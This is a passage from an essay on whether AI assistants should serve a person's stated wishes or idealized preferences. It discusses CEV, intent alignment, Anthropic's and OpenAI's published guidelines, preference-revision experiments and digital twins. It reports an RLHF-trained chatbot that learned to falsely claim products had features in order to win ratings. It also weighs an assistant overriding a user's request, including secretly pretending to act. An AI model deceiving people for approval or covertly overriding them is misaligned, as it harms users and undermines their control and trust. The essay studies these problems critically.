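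This reply works best against the objection that no advisor could know what every possible life would be like. To predict whether Marta, the trial lawyer, would flourish in a convent, an AI wouldn't need anyone to live both lives. It could look at how other combative people had fared in convents, and its forecast could be useful without being perfect. Muehlhauser and crazy88 admit that even in a parliament of Marta's possible selves, nobody could compare all the lives, and that this might be fatal to a definition of value. They think personal CEV could still work if the selves know enough between them to produce a good result.

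Better simulations might make the forecast more accurate, but if the AI simulated Marta's ten years in the convent in enough detail, it might create someone who actually lived through the two years of misery. Muehlhauser and crazy88 raise this worry, and Yudkowsky says the AI's model of possible experiences should be abstract, so that it doesn't create people while deciding whether to create them. An AI may therefore have to accept a rougher estimate than it could otherwise make.

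The defence is weaker against indeterminacy. Combining thermometer readings of 19, 20 and 24 degrees makes sense because the room has a temperature. When the settled and restless versions of Ines disagree about emigrating, combining their scores makes sense only if one choice really is better for her. On Heathwood's theory, one choice could be better, because one of the two lives may satisfy more of the desires she would actually have. But if her good is just what her informed selves want, and they want different things, a more accurate AI would detect the disagreement more reliably without resolving it.

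In such cases, CEV leaves alone whatever doesn't cohere. This is sensible for a superintelligence deciding whether to interfere with people's choices, but less useful to Ines, who has asked for advice and will stay in her job by default if she doesn't get any. Arbital's treatment of groups suggests an alternative. If two people want different kinds of juice and you can bring only one, you look for a kind they both like, and if there isn't one, you might flip a coin. Similarly, Ines might accept retraining as an option that suits both her selves. She probably wouldn't want her assistant to flip a coin about emigrating, even if neither choice was better for her, because she may want to make that choice herself.

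Alienation is also less of a threat if the idealized self's verdict is only evidence of what is good for the person. Suppose an AI extrapolates Carlsmith and gets galaxy Joe, who wants a world of incomprehensible lights. If nothing can be good for Carlsmith unless it engages him, the AI should conclude that something went wrong and extrapolate less. But an AI that rejected every verdict the person found strange would also reject good advice that they hadn't yet learned to appreciate. CEV requires that the person become more like the person they wished to be, which should exclude some alien selves. It also requires that the extrapolation go as the person would wish, which should exclude more. This second requirement again raises Carlsmith's question of which self's wishes about the procedure should count.

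An AI that treats an advisor's advice as evidence can also check whether it fits the actual person. If an extrapolated self thinks the person would be better off dead, but the person enjoys most days and is looking forward to the summer, the AI has good reason to distrust the verdict. Muehlhauser and crazy88 still count the possibility of such a verdict as an objection to personal CEV, because a procedure that endorsed killing the person it was meant to help would be unlikely to lead to what Yudkowsky calls a "Nice Place to Live".

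Acting on an estimate also has a risk that defining a person's good doesn't have. A philosopher's theory can wrongly imply that someone would be better off dead without harming them, but a powerful AI that made the same mistake might kill them. Personal CEV can tolerate more errors than a definition can, but only errors that the person could survive and the AI could correct.

### What does the principal want?

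Christiano later proposed a more modest aim that doesn't mention an idealized self. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he called an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. People often call this intent alignment, because it concerns what the AI is trying to do, not whether it succeeds. In his example, an AI buys apples because it thinks its user likes them, but the user prefers oranges. The AI is still aligned because it was trying to do what the user wanted.

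The definition leaves open what it means for a person to want something. Christiano acknowledged this and treated clarifying it as part of the alignment problem.

Owen, a hypothetical student, is moving to Vienna in the spring and taking an evening German class. Every week the class has to write a short practice letter. The night before each class, Owen is tired and tells his AI assistant to write it for him. Nobody grades the letters, so this isn't cheating. What does Owen want?

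His instruction is to write a letter in German, and an assistant that serves the instruction should write one. His present goal is to get through tomorrow's class without embarrassment. An assistant that serves this goal might keep the letter short and the grammar simple, so that he can read it aloud and the teacher won't ask him to explain the subjunctive. His considered interest is probably to be able to speak German when he gets to Vienna, and the assistant would serve that better by helping him write the letter himself.

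An assistant that always follows Owen's instructions can still harm him. Suppose a free evening is worth 2 to him, and the German practice he would get from writing one letter himself is worth 3 by the spring. On a tired evening he counts later benefits at half their value, so the practice seems worth only 1.5 and he asks the assistant to write the letter. After thirty weeks of this, he has gained 60 in free evenings but given up 90 in German practice, and he can't talk to his landlord.

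Following Owen's present goal wouldn't help much either, because on each of those evenings he really did want to avoid embarrassment the next day. The assistant would be trying to do what he wanted, and on one reading of Christiano's definition it would be aligned with him throughout. The definition doesn't specify which version of Owen the assistant should listen to, though that doesn't make it wrong.

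Christiano's other writings favour some idealization, though of a narrower kind than CEV. *Approval-Directed Agents* (2014) describes an AI that chooses whichever action its overseer would rate most highly after considering it at length. Christiano has also described the target as a person's short-term preferences on reflection. These are preferences about what the AI should do now, including whether it should keep the person informed and in control, rather than about how the person's whole life or the distant future should go.

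The assistant would ask what Owen would want it to do tonight if he thought carefully. He might want it to correct his own draft, or to write the letter this once because he has a fever. The assistant wouldn't have to decide whether moving to Vienna was a good idea. This avoids most of the difficulty of comparing whole lives, because the imagined Owen is judging one action on one evening. Some difficulty remains, since his answer could depend on whether he is tired or rested, and on whether he knows what it is like to live in a city where he can't follow a conversation.

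### What Anthropic tells Claude

Two leading developers have published long documents about how their assistants should treat the people they serve. Both documents describe intended behavior, and neither developer promises that its models always behave that way.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the character and behaviour that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Carlsmith, one of its two lead authors, also wrote about the limits of idealized values. Anthropic's online edition describes the document as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude and as having a crucial role in training.

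Askell and colleagues use "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. These are Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and the users who talk to it. Helping them doesn't mean "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". Claude should pay attention to five things, which in Owen's case might work out as follows:

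- His immediate desires are for a letter. Claude should interpret what he asks for "neither too literally nor too liberally".
- His final goals are the "deeper motivations or objectives behind" the request. These could be getting through the class or learning German, depending on what he has told Claude.
- His background desiderata are standards that he might not think to mention, such as that the letter should use only grammar the class has covered.
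- His autonomy is his right to make decisions "within [his] own life and purview", which surely include how he spends his evenings.
- His wellbeing includes his "long-term flourishing", and not only his immediate interests.

The first three come from what Owen actually wants, including wants he hasn't put into words. None of them requires an informed or rational version of him. The last goes beyond his present wants, but Askell and colleagues don't define flourishing as what an ideal Owen would choose.

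They do idealize when they discuss dependence on Claude, which they accept if it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". A user who wants some code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can just supply it. But they make an exception for people who have said they want to improve their own skills. Owen's enrolment in a German class is good evidence that he wants this, provided Claude knows about it.

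The test doesn't specify how long the person reflects, what they learn first or what mood they are in. This hardly matters for Owen, who would probably give the same answer on a quiet Sunday morning as after a year in Vienna. It matters more for someone who relies on Claude for company. They might endorse that reliance after an hour's thought but regret it after a year in which they had made close friends. Askell and colleagues say that Claude can provide emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. That advice seems reasonable whichever of the person's reflective selves we consult.

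The test is also much narrower than an ideal-advisor theory. It covers only whether a person would approve of one kind of relationship with a machine, and is closer to Christiano's short-term preferences on reflection than to Railton's definition of a person's good.

Claude can draw on "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about being a positive presence in someone's life instead of imposing its own idea of what is good for people. Askell and colleagues say that people generally see flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation as corrosive, and honesty and support for a person's growth as signs of real care. This approach resembles Mill's appeal to experienced judges rather than an idealization of the individual, and it shares the weakness that a particular person may differ from the majority. But Claude can use it even when it has seen only a few messages from someone.

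Askell and colleagues also say that Claude shouldn't make too many assumptions about what a user "really" wants "beyond what is reasonable", and that it should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. An AI that pursued personal CEV would have no such limit on interpreting people, because its whole job would be to work out what they really want.

### What OpenAI tells its models

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, and to think about how to help users with their long-term goals. A model could "politely push back" against a request that ran counter to "the user's best interests as reasonably inferred from the context", but it had to respect the user's final decision. Under these instructions, an assistant could remind Owen why he joined the class and offer to correct a draft, but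 it would write the letter if he still wanted it.

OpenAI didn't say what makes something in a person's "best interests", though the phrase sounds like it comes from a theory of personal good. The model had to infer this from the context rather than from what the user would want with more information. OpenAI also told its models to assume, unless there was evidence to the contrary, that users have goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being" and a weak preference for things such as self-actualization, kindness and truth. These assumptions are guesses about what actual people want. They may often match what a person's idealized self would want, because a reasonable person already wants to avoid many of the mistakes that idealizing would correct.

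OpenAI set stricter limits on actions than on advice. If a user was having trouble with a colleague, a model could suggest ways to approach the colleague but could never message them on its own initiative. For longer tasks, the model and the user had to agree on a scope that covered what the model could do, what it could spend and when it had to ask. If stepping outside this scope seemed to be in the user's best interest, the model could only ask for permission, whereas an AI guided by personal CEV would treat that interest as a reason to act.

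Someone else's instructions can also protect a user's considered interests. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells an AI mathematics tutor to give hints, not solutions. A ninth-grade student tells it to ignore this and solve the problem. The model should keep giving hints, because developers have more authority than users. The student may be glad of this later, but the model doesn't need to predict that, because the developer has already decided what the student needs. Owen's language school could have given a similar instruction if it had supplied his assistant.

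Some protections apply regardless of what anyone would endorse. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the October 2025 version added a section on respecting users' ties to the real world, which discourages behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. The section has the highest level of authority, so neither users nor developers can override it. Anthropic's test would, at least in principle, allow emotional reliance that the person would endorse on reflection.

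On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the guidance in its Model Spec under five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company's description of this value as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". OpenAI also added a section on how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend and prefer. The reason given in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* is that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

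The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them "philosophically and practically similar". He complained that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Owen's request is a modest example of a difficult case, because his instruction, his goal for tomorrow and his reasons for joining the class all matter to him.

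The proposals and documents differ in how much they change the person whose wishes they consult:

| Proposal or document | Key words or idea | What these change about the person |
|---|---|---|
| CEV (2004) | "if we knew more, thought faster" | Knowledge, reasoning, self-knowledge and character |
| Christiano's approval-directed agent (2014) | What an overseer would rate highly after long consideration | Time to think about one action |
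| Askell and colleagues (January 2026) | What a person "would endorse on reflection" | Reflection, of no stated length or kind |
| OpenAI (October 2025) | "best interests as reasonably inferred from the context" | Nothing |
| OpenAI (October 2026), as Newsroom America quotes it | "what matters to them" | Nothing |

Human agency, another of OpenAI's five values, suggests a different way to use what an ideal advisor would know. Newsroom America reports that it means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An assistant that worked this way could tell Owen that after thirty borrowed letters he will probably struggle to rent a flat in German, and offer to work on the first paragraph with him for ten minutes. It wouldn't need to calculate what a better-informed Owen would want. Owen would know some of what his ideal advisor knows and could decide for himself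 whether to write the letter.

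## Can a person's considered preferences be measured or predicted?

An assistant that follows what a person would endorse on reflection has to predict how that person would reflect. Researchers can test some such predictions by giving people a reason to reconsider a choice and seeing what they do.

### Changing one's mind about a lottery

In 1952 the economist Maurice Allais presented Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, with some hypothetical lotteries. Savage's answers broke a principle of his own theory. The lotteries below have the same structure, with invented prizes and 100 tickets:

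| Option | Tickets 1–5 | Tickets 6–25 | Tickets 26–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, safe | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Monday, risky | $0 | $30 | $20 |
| Tuesday, safe | $20 | $20 | $0 |
| Tuesday, risky | $0 | $30 | $0 |

On each day, tickets 26 to 100 pay the same whichever option you take, so under Savage's sure-thing principle they shouldn't affect your choice. The other tickets offer the same choice on both days, so you should take the safe option twice or the risky option twice. Many people take the safe option on Monday and the risky one on Tuesday. Allais thought this was reasonable, because only Monday's safe option guarantees a prize. Savage thought it over, changed his answer and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

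In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would do the same. They showed each of 29 subjects an argument against the answers that subject had given, then let them choose again. The most common pattern was still to violate the principle. The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, but *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) cites a recent replication with the same result.

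That replication had 147 subjects, who played for money. Sixty of them violated the principle at first, and 32 of these complied with it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who complied at first, 33 violated it after reading Allais's argument. In all, 65 people switched, but the number of violators rose only from 60 to 61.

Some of these people would probably have switched without reading anything, since people often answer the same question differently on two occasions. Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who hopes that a good argument will lead people to agree. Each subject read only the case against their own first answer. If we treated their second answers as their considered preferences, we would credit many of them with a view they might have given up after reading the other side. An ideal advisor would have to consider both arguments, and the experiment didn't test which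 answer people would settle on after reading both.

### Which choices do people call mistakes?

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, used a procedure that relies less on persuasion. They confronted people with conflicts between their own decisions. Their 110 subjects, most of them undergraduates at Ohio State University, went through three stages:

1. They read a set of rules for choosing between lotteries and decided, for each rule, whether to let it choose for them or to make the choice themselves.
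2. They answered 33 questions about particular lotteries. Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked questions on which people often break the rules.
3. Whenever an answer conflicted with a rule they had adopted, they saw the two together. They could change the answer, drop the rule, do both or leave the conflict alone.

Any of these decisions could determine what a subject was paid, so there was a reason to take each one seriously.

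One of the rules says that removing an option you didn't choose shouldn't change your choice among the others. Suppose a black lottery gives a 20 percent chance of $10, a grey one a 40 percent chance of $6 and a white one a 20 percent chance of $7. Someone might choose black from all three, then choose grey once white is gone. White offers a smaller prize than black at the same odds, so it makes black look good by comparison.

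Subjects might have adopted rules just to please the experimenters or to save effort. To check, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the reverse of each rule. Under transitivity, for example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose A over C, while under the reversed rule they should choose C over A. Subjects adopted the ordinary rules about 85 percent of the time and the reversed ones about 10 percent of the time.

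Adopting a rule didn't help people follow it. Subjects broke a rule 30 percent of the time if they had adopted it and 24 percent of the time if they hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When subjects saw that they had broken a rule they wanted to follow, they changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 47 percent of cases, dropped the rule in 13 percent, and left the conflict as it was in 37 percent.

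Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the person's own standards. They give the revised choices more authority because subjects made them with strictly more information, having seen both the rule and what it implied. This is a small-scale version of the argument for an ideal advisor. The 37 percent who still wanted both the rule and the choices that broke it are a problem for this argument, because they had the same information.

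Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data for each rule separately. If people revise their choices because they respect a rule, they should do so more often for the ordinary rules than for the reversed ones. Bayle and colleagues found clear evidence of this for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the rule about removing options. They then tested the rule about removing options in a new online experiment with 451 people and confirmed the original findings, though the effects were smaller.

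The results were different for the independence rule, a close relative of Savage's principle. In a separate online experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck, people changed 31 percent of the conflicting lottery choices to fit the rule, and also 31 percent to fit its reverse. At least some of these revisions seem to come from a wish to agree with whatever one said earlier. Subjects with lower scores on a test of cognitive reflection were more likely to bring their choices into line. They may have made more careless errors at first, or been more willing to go along with a rule on the screen.

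Bayle and colleagues suggest that people have trouble seeing that they have broken the more complicated rules, even when someone points it out. If so, a longer explanation might produce more agreement, but in the replication of Slovic and Tversky's study, explaining how the sure-thing principle applied to subjects' own choices didn't reduce violations overall.

### Does expertise or delay help?

Trained thinkers may be better people to study than undergraduates because their judgments may be steadier. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave professional philosophers and other academics versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people by sacrificing one. They varied the order of the cases. They also asked participants to choose between two responses to a disease, and described the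 same outcomes either as lives saved or as deaths.

The order and wording of the cases affected philosophers' judgments at least as much as other people's. Asking participants to wait and consider other ways of describing a case didn't reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among participants who were familiar with the problems, or even among philosophers who reported expertise on these issues.

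This gives some empirical support to the worry that an ideal self's wishes could depend on the order in which it learned the facts. It doesn't show that the effect would last. Two philosophers who started with different cases and disagreed at first might reach the same view after a month of reading and argument. The experiments tested only the effect of a brief pause, and the theories require much more reflection than that.

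These studies suggest that people's answers converge when the mistake is easy to see and few people defend it, as with being swayed by the white lottery. When there are reasonable arguments on both sides, a little reflection can move people in either direction.

Short experiments also leave out most of what made idealization difficult. Subjects in Nielsen and Rehbeck's study spent about an hour on lotteries worth at most $30. None of them had to live with an option for ten years or become a different sort of person to appreciate it. The experiments also test whether someone's choices are consistent, so a person with almost any desires, including Rawls's grass-counter, could pass every test in this literature.

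### Rating advice after seeing what happens

Developers usually train assistants on much less considered judgments than these. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers and pick the better one, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answer they pick. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) points out that these comparisons don't record why someone preferred an answer or how strongly. RLHF therefore treats a passing taste the same way as a deep moral commitment.

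Raters also usually judge advice before anyone has acted on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this rewards a model for making people optimistic. Their alternative is to show the rater a simulation of what the advice leads to. In their main example, a shop's chatbot advises a customer on televisions:

1. The customer needs a television with 8K resolution and wants the cheapest one that has it. The chatbot can see the specifications of three models, and the customer can't.
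2. After talking to the chatbot, the customer buys one of the three or leaves.
3. A language model simulates the outcome, for example by telling the customer whether the television they bought really has 8K resolution.
4. The customer compares this experience with one from another shop and says which was better.
5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give the kind of advice that the customer preferred.

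Ordinary RLHF leaves out the third step. A language model also simulated the customer during training, so no person rated anything until the chatbots were finished.

Liang and colleagues could measure how well each chatbot really served its customers because they had assigned the customers' needs themselves. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a television that doesn't meet the customer's needs scores −1. Buying one that does scores the price of the cheapest suitable model divided by the price paid. If the suitable models cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the more expensive one scores 1,438 / 1,860, or about 0.77.

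With immediate ratings, one of the chatbots reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' real score fell to −0.71. It had learned to say that televisions had features they lacked. With simulated hindsight, average satisfaction was 0.41, but the real score rose to 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then tested two finished chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. The customers who had bought something could also return it, which gave a measure of regret:

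| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning it (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people liked the two chatbots almost equally. A developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

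The simulation can help even if it isn't very accurate. A chatbot can raise an immediate rating by misleading the customer about what will happen, but it can't change how many pixels the simulated television has. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large model that simulated outcomes with the small one they were training, the real score was still positive, at 0.12 instead of 0.18.

### How much hindsight is enough?

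In Sidgwick's idealization, which is behind this method, a person accurately foresees the consequences of every course open to them. Liang and colleagues supply the consequences of one course and ask for a judgment about one piece of advice. This is far more practical, but it matters that they leave out the other courses.

In a case that Liang and colleagues report as a failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one for $950 and one for $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model was suitable. The customer bought it. The simulated hindsight was limited, so it would confirm that the dishwasher had adjustable racks but would not reveal that the customer could have saved $180. Cases like this are why theorists of informed desire usually require knowledge of the alternatives. Liang and colleagues also tried giving the rater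 full information about every option, which brought satisfaction and the real score closer together.

Hindsight also has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues give a bound on how much a rater can miss by looking only *N* steps ahead. Suppose each step counts for a fraction γ of the one before it, and the benefits at any step lie between a lowest value *r*<sub>min</sub> and a highest value *r*<sub>max</sub>. The comparison between two options can then be wrong by at most:

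γ<sup>*N*+1</sup>(*r*<sub>max</sub> − *r*<sub>min</sub>) / (1 − γ)

The largest possible difference between the options over all time is (*r*<sub>max</sub> − *r*<sub>min</sub>) / (1 − γ), so the share of it that the rater could miss is γ<sup>*N*+1</sup>. Suppose each step is a month and the rater sees the first eleven, so *N* is 10. If γ is 0.9, the rater could miss up to 0.9<sup>11</sup>, or about 31 percent. If the person cares nearly as much about later years as about this one, so that γ is 0.99, the rater could miss up to about 90 percent.

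A few months of hindsight may therefore be enough to judge the purchase of a television but nearly useless for judging the choice of a career. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer decisions with many stages will need a more adaptable kind of simulation.

Looking back after a longer time also raises the older problem that a person's standards can change. The customer's requirement stays the same throughout, so hindsight can only correct beliefs about the product. Marta, the trial lawyer, would look back from the convent with new standards as well as new information, so an assistant couldn't treat her high rating as the judgment she would have made as a lawyer if she had known the facts.

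### Drawing out a person's values in conversation

Judging whether someone has behaved respectfully is harder than judging a television by its specifications, because people may not have decided what they mean by respect. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) presents a system that helps each user work out what they mean and then judges new cases on that user's behalf.

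In their first study, 21 participants watched a simulated agent gather apples in a small orchard, where other agents had plots of their own. The system took each participant through the following steps:

1. It showed a few clips, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. The participant said whether the agent was being respectful in each and explained why.
2. A language model guessed which features the participant was relying on, such as whether the agent stayed in its own plot. It also suggested features they might have overlooked.
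3. The participant responded to these guesses and suggestions. Anyone whose idea of respect had changed could go back and judge the clips again.
4. The system found the new clip it was least sure about and asked the participant to explain their view of it.
5. From then on, a language model with the whole conversation in front of it judged further clips as this participant would.

The fourth step uses a simple measure of uncertainty. If the model gives a clip a probability *p* of being respectful and *q* of being disrespectful, its uncertainty is:

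*U* = 1 − |*p* − *q*|

A clip with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 scores 0.9, while one with 0.95 and 0.05 scores 0.1. The system selects the first clip for its question because the participant's answer will be more informative.

Participants then labelled 50 clips themselves. They agreed only modestly with one another, and a single model trained on everybody's labels did no better than guessing. The system's judgments matched the individual participant's labels 68 percent of the time, after adjusting for one label being more common than the other. A version that collected explanations without the reflective conversation matched 59 percent of the time. In a second study, nine participants decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and the figures were 65 percent with the conversation and 53 percent without it.

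This approximates a different part of the ideal advisor. Participants learned something about themselves, much like the campaigner against green shoes who reads a printout of their own emotions, but very little about the world. They also considered alternatives they hadn't thought of. Several said the system's suggestions had led them to revise what they meant by respect.

That makes the scores harder to interpret. Participants labelled the clips after the conversation, so their labels may reflect the system's suggestions. A system that persuaded everyone to adopt the same eccentric idea of respect would then predict their labels very well. The version without reflection may also have done worse partly because it had no record of a conversation that had changed the participants' minds. Blair and colleagues showed that the system can predict people's labels after a conversation with it, but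 not whether the conversation had clarified their values or replaced them. One could test this by asking the participants again a month later, or by having them talk to a second system that made different suggestions.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews a large body of research on how questions shape the preferences they are supposed to measure. People may rank the same options differently when they choose between them, rate them or put a price on them. A conversation about a person's values involves extended questioning, so it would probably affect those values too.

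Reflection isn't always worth the effort if the only aim is prediction. In the study of crashes, a small neural network trained on 30 of a participant's labels matched the participant 79 percent of the time, compared with the 65 percent that Blair and colleagues achieved with conversation. Their system needed only six examples, but people willing to label 30 cases can get a better prediction without explaining themselves.

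### Predicting a particular person

Other researchers have tried to predict individuals across a much wider range of questions. They give a language model detailed information about one person and have it answer as that person would. The result is often called a digital twin.

For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model then predicted each person's answers to the General Social Survey, which covers a wide range of social and political attitudes. Its predictions matched people's answers 85 percent as accurately as people matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later.

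The comparison with the person's own consistency is important. Suppose someone gives the same answer on both occasions 80 percent of the time, and a model matches their answers 68 percent of the time. The adjusted accuracy is:

0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85

A forecast cannot be expected to be much more reliable than the person it describes, so a raw accuracy of 68 percent is better than it may sound.

Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, found a much weaker match. They built digital twins of people from extensive earlier data, then compared the twins' answers with those people's own answers in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The average correlation was about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's did. The two findings are compatible, since a two-hour interview about someone's life probably reveals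 more about their politics than about how they will react to an unfamiliar experiment.

Doctors need such predictions when patients can't speak for themselves, and they usually ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) combined 16 studies and found that these surrogates predicted patients' choices correctly 68 percent of the time. Philosophers and doctors have therefore proposed a patient preference predictor, which would estimate the patient's choice from data. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp et al., 2024) suggests training a language model on the patient's own writing and past decisions.

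The 68 percent is the accuracy such a predictor has to beat, and patients' own consistency over time is a reasonable ceiling. But researchers usually get the answers they score predictions against by asking people about hypothetical illnesses. A healthy man may say he would rather die than live on a ventilator, without knowing what that life is like or how well he might adapt to it. A perfect predictor would predict his refusal even if it rested on a misunderstanding. Respect for his decisions may require this, but the prediction is still about what he would say, and an ideal advisor might disagree with him.

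The same goes for Owen, who asks his assistant to write his German letters whenever he is tired. An accurate digital twin of him would reproduce that request.

### Behaviour doesn't separate desires from errors

We can check a forecast of what Owen will ask for tonight, or of what he will say next year in Vienna when he knows how useful German would have been, if we wait and see. But next year's Owen will still be an ordinary person, with new information and new blind spots. Nobody can ask his ideal self what it wants, so we can never directly score a forecast of its wishes.

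One might hope to get around this by observing Owen so thoroughly that his real preferences became obvious. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this can't work without further assumptions. They divide a person into a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and errors. The person's behaviour in every possible situation is the policy π, so that:

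*p*(*R*) = π

An observer sees only π and has to work out the other two. Here are two explanations of Owen's requests:

- Owen wants a free evening more than he wants to practise German, and he chooses well.
- Owen wants to practise German more than he wants a free evening, and tiredness makes him choose badly.

Both explanations predict that he will ask for the letter tonight. If he acts differently on another occasion, for example by signing up for another course, we can adjust each explanation to fit. Perhaps he enjoys the idea of being a student, or perhaps he thinks more clearly in the daytime.

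Armstrong and Mindermann's proof is short. For any behaviour, there is a planner (a way of turning wants into actions) that produces it whatever the person wants, so the behaviour is compatible with every set of wants. More observation doesn't help, because they already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. They also show that an AI acting on its best guess about the person's wants can't rule out doing at least half as badly as the worst possible case.

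Scientists face a similar problem whenever several theories fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that simplicity makes things worse here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Three absurd explanations of Owen come out among the simplest:

| What Owen wants | How he chooses |
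|---|---|
| Nothing at all | He just behaves as he does |
| To do exactly what he does at each moment | Perfectly |
| To avoid doing what he does at each moment | As badly as possible |

Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce Owen's behaviour. These three contain almost nothing else. A sensible explanation must also describe his biases in detail, including how much tiredness affects him and in which decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not claim to prove, that this extra detail makes the sensible explanation considerably longer.

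Simplicity also fails to distinguish an explanation of someone's behaviour from its opposite. Suppose we explain Owen's behaviour by assuming that he wants to learn German and pursues this with certain biases. We could instead assume the reverse of all his wants and the reverse of the way he acts on them. The two reversals cancel out, so the new explanation predicts the same behaviour, and the program that expresses it is only a few symbols longer.

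These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation had the shortest description. They also apply only to inferences from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which looking inside the person would help. Alice has a very good hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think Bob probably has worse cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and think his confident manner means he has better cards. If we could see how she reached her decision, we would know whether she was calculating odds or studying Bob. But we would first have to know which parts of her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob, and that requires further assumptions.

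People routinely judge each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Anyone who sees a thirsty person reach for a glass of bleach assumes they are making a mistake, not that they want to be poisoned. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which observation alone can't supply, about what people are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it.

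Asking Owen directly still requires such assumptions. His answer is one more piece of behaviour, and we need some reason to trust what he says on a quiet Sunday more than what he types when he's tired in the evening. The methods above rely on similar assumptions. Nielsen and Rehbeck assume that a choice someone revises after seeing a conflict was a mistake. Liang and colleagues assume that a rating is better once the rater knows the outcome. Blair and colleagues assume that people's labels mean more after a conversation about their values.

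These assumptions are reasonable in the cases the researchers studied, and we can argue about them openly, as Bayle and colleagues did. For instance, people revised their choices as often to fit a rule as to fit its reverse, which is a good reason to doubt that every revision corrects a mistake. An assistant that concludes Owen really wants to practise his German is also assuming that his decision to join the class reveals more about him than his requests on tired evenings do. Most people would agree, and Owen probably would too, but the assistant couldn't have learned this just by counting his requests.

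## When should an AI follow its estimate instead of the person's word?

An assistant that knows someone well will sometimes predict that, on reflection, they would reject what they are asking for. Suppose Ruth is an accountant at a water company, with a permanent job, no dependants and enough savings to live on for seven months. One evening she tells her AI assistant that she wants to open a pottery studio, and asks it to send her resignation letter in the morning, draw up a budget and write to a landlord.

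The assistant can read Ruth's email and bank statements. It has a record of the bad performance review she received that afternoon and of two earlier business ideas she gave up within weeks. It also has figures showing studios in her town usually take about eighteen months to break even. It estimates an 80 percent chance that she would reject the plan if she thought it over properly. Ruth herself would bear almost all the harm from a mistake, so other people's interests don't complicate the choice.

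The assistant could respond in five ways:

| Response | What the assistant does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Sends the letter and does the rest | Ruth resigns without knowing the figures |
| Inform | Tells her how long studios take to break even, then does as she asks | Its choice of facts may tilt her decision |
| Question | Asks whether she would want this without the bad review | She may give the answers that the questions invite |
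| Delay | Holds the letter until Monday | The landlord may find another tenant |
| Override | Doesn't send the letter, whatever she says | Ruth loses control of a decision about her own life |

It is much worse for an assistant to override a person secretly than openly. If the assistant openly declines to send Ruth's resignation letter, she can write one herself in ten minutes, but if it pretends to have sent the letter, she may sign a lease believing that she has resigned.

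### Telling her is a test of the estimate

If the assistant predicts that Ruth would change her mind once she knew the figures, it can test the prediction by showing her the figures. Suppose that if the prediction is right, there is only a 10 percent chance that she will still want to resign after seeing them. If it is wrong, there is a 90 percent chance. She reads the figures and says she still wants to go. The probability that the assistant was right is now:

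(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

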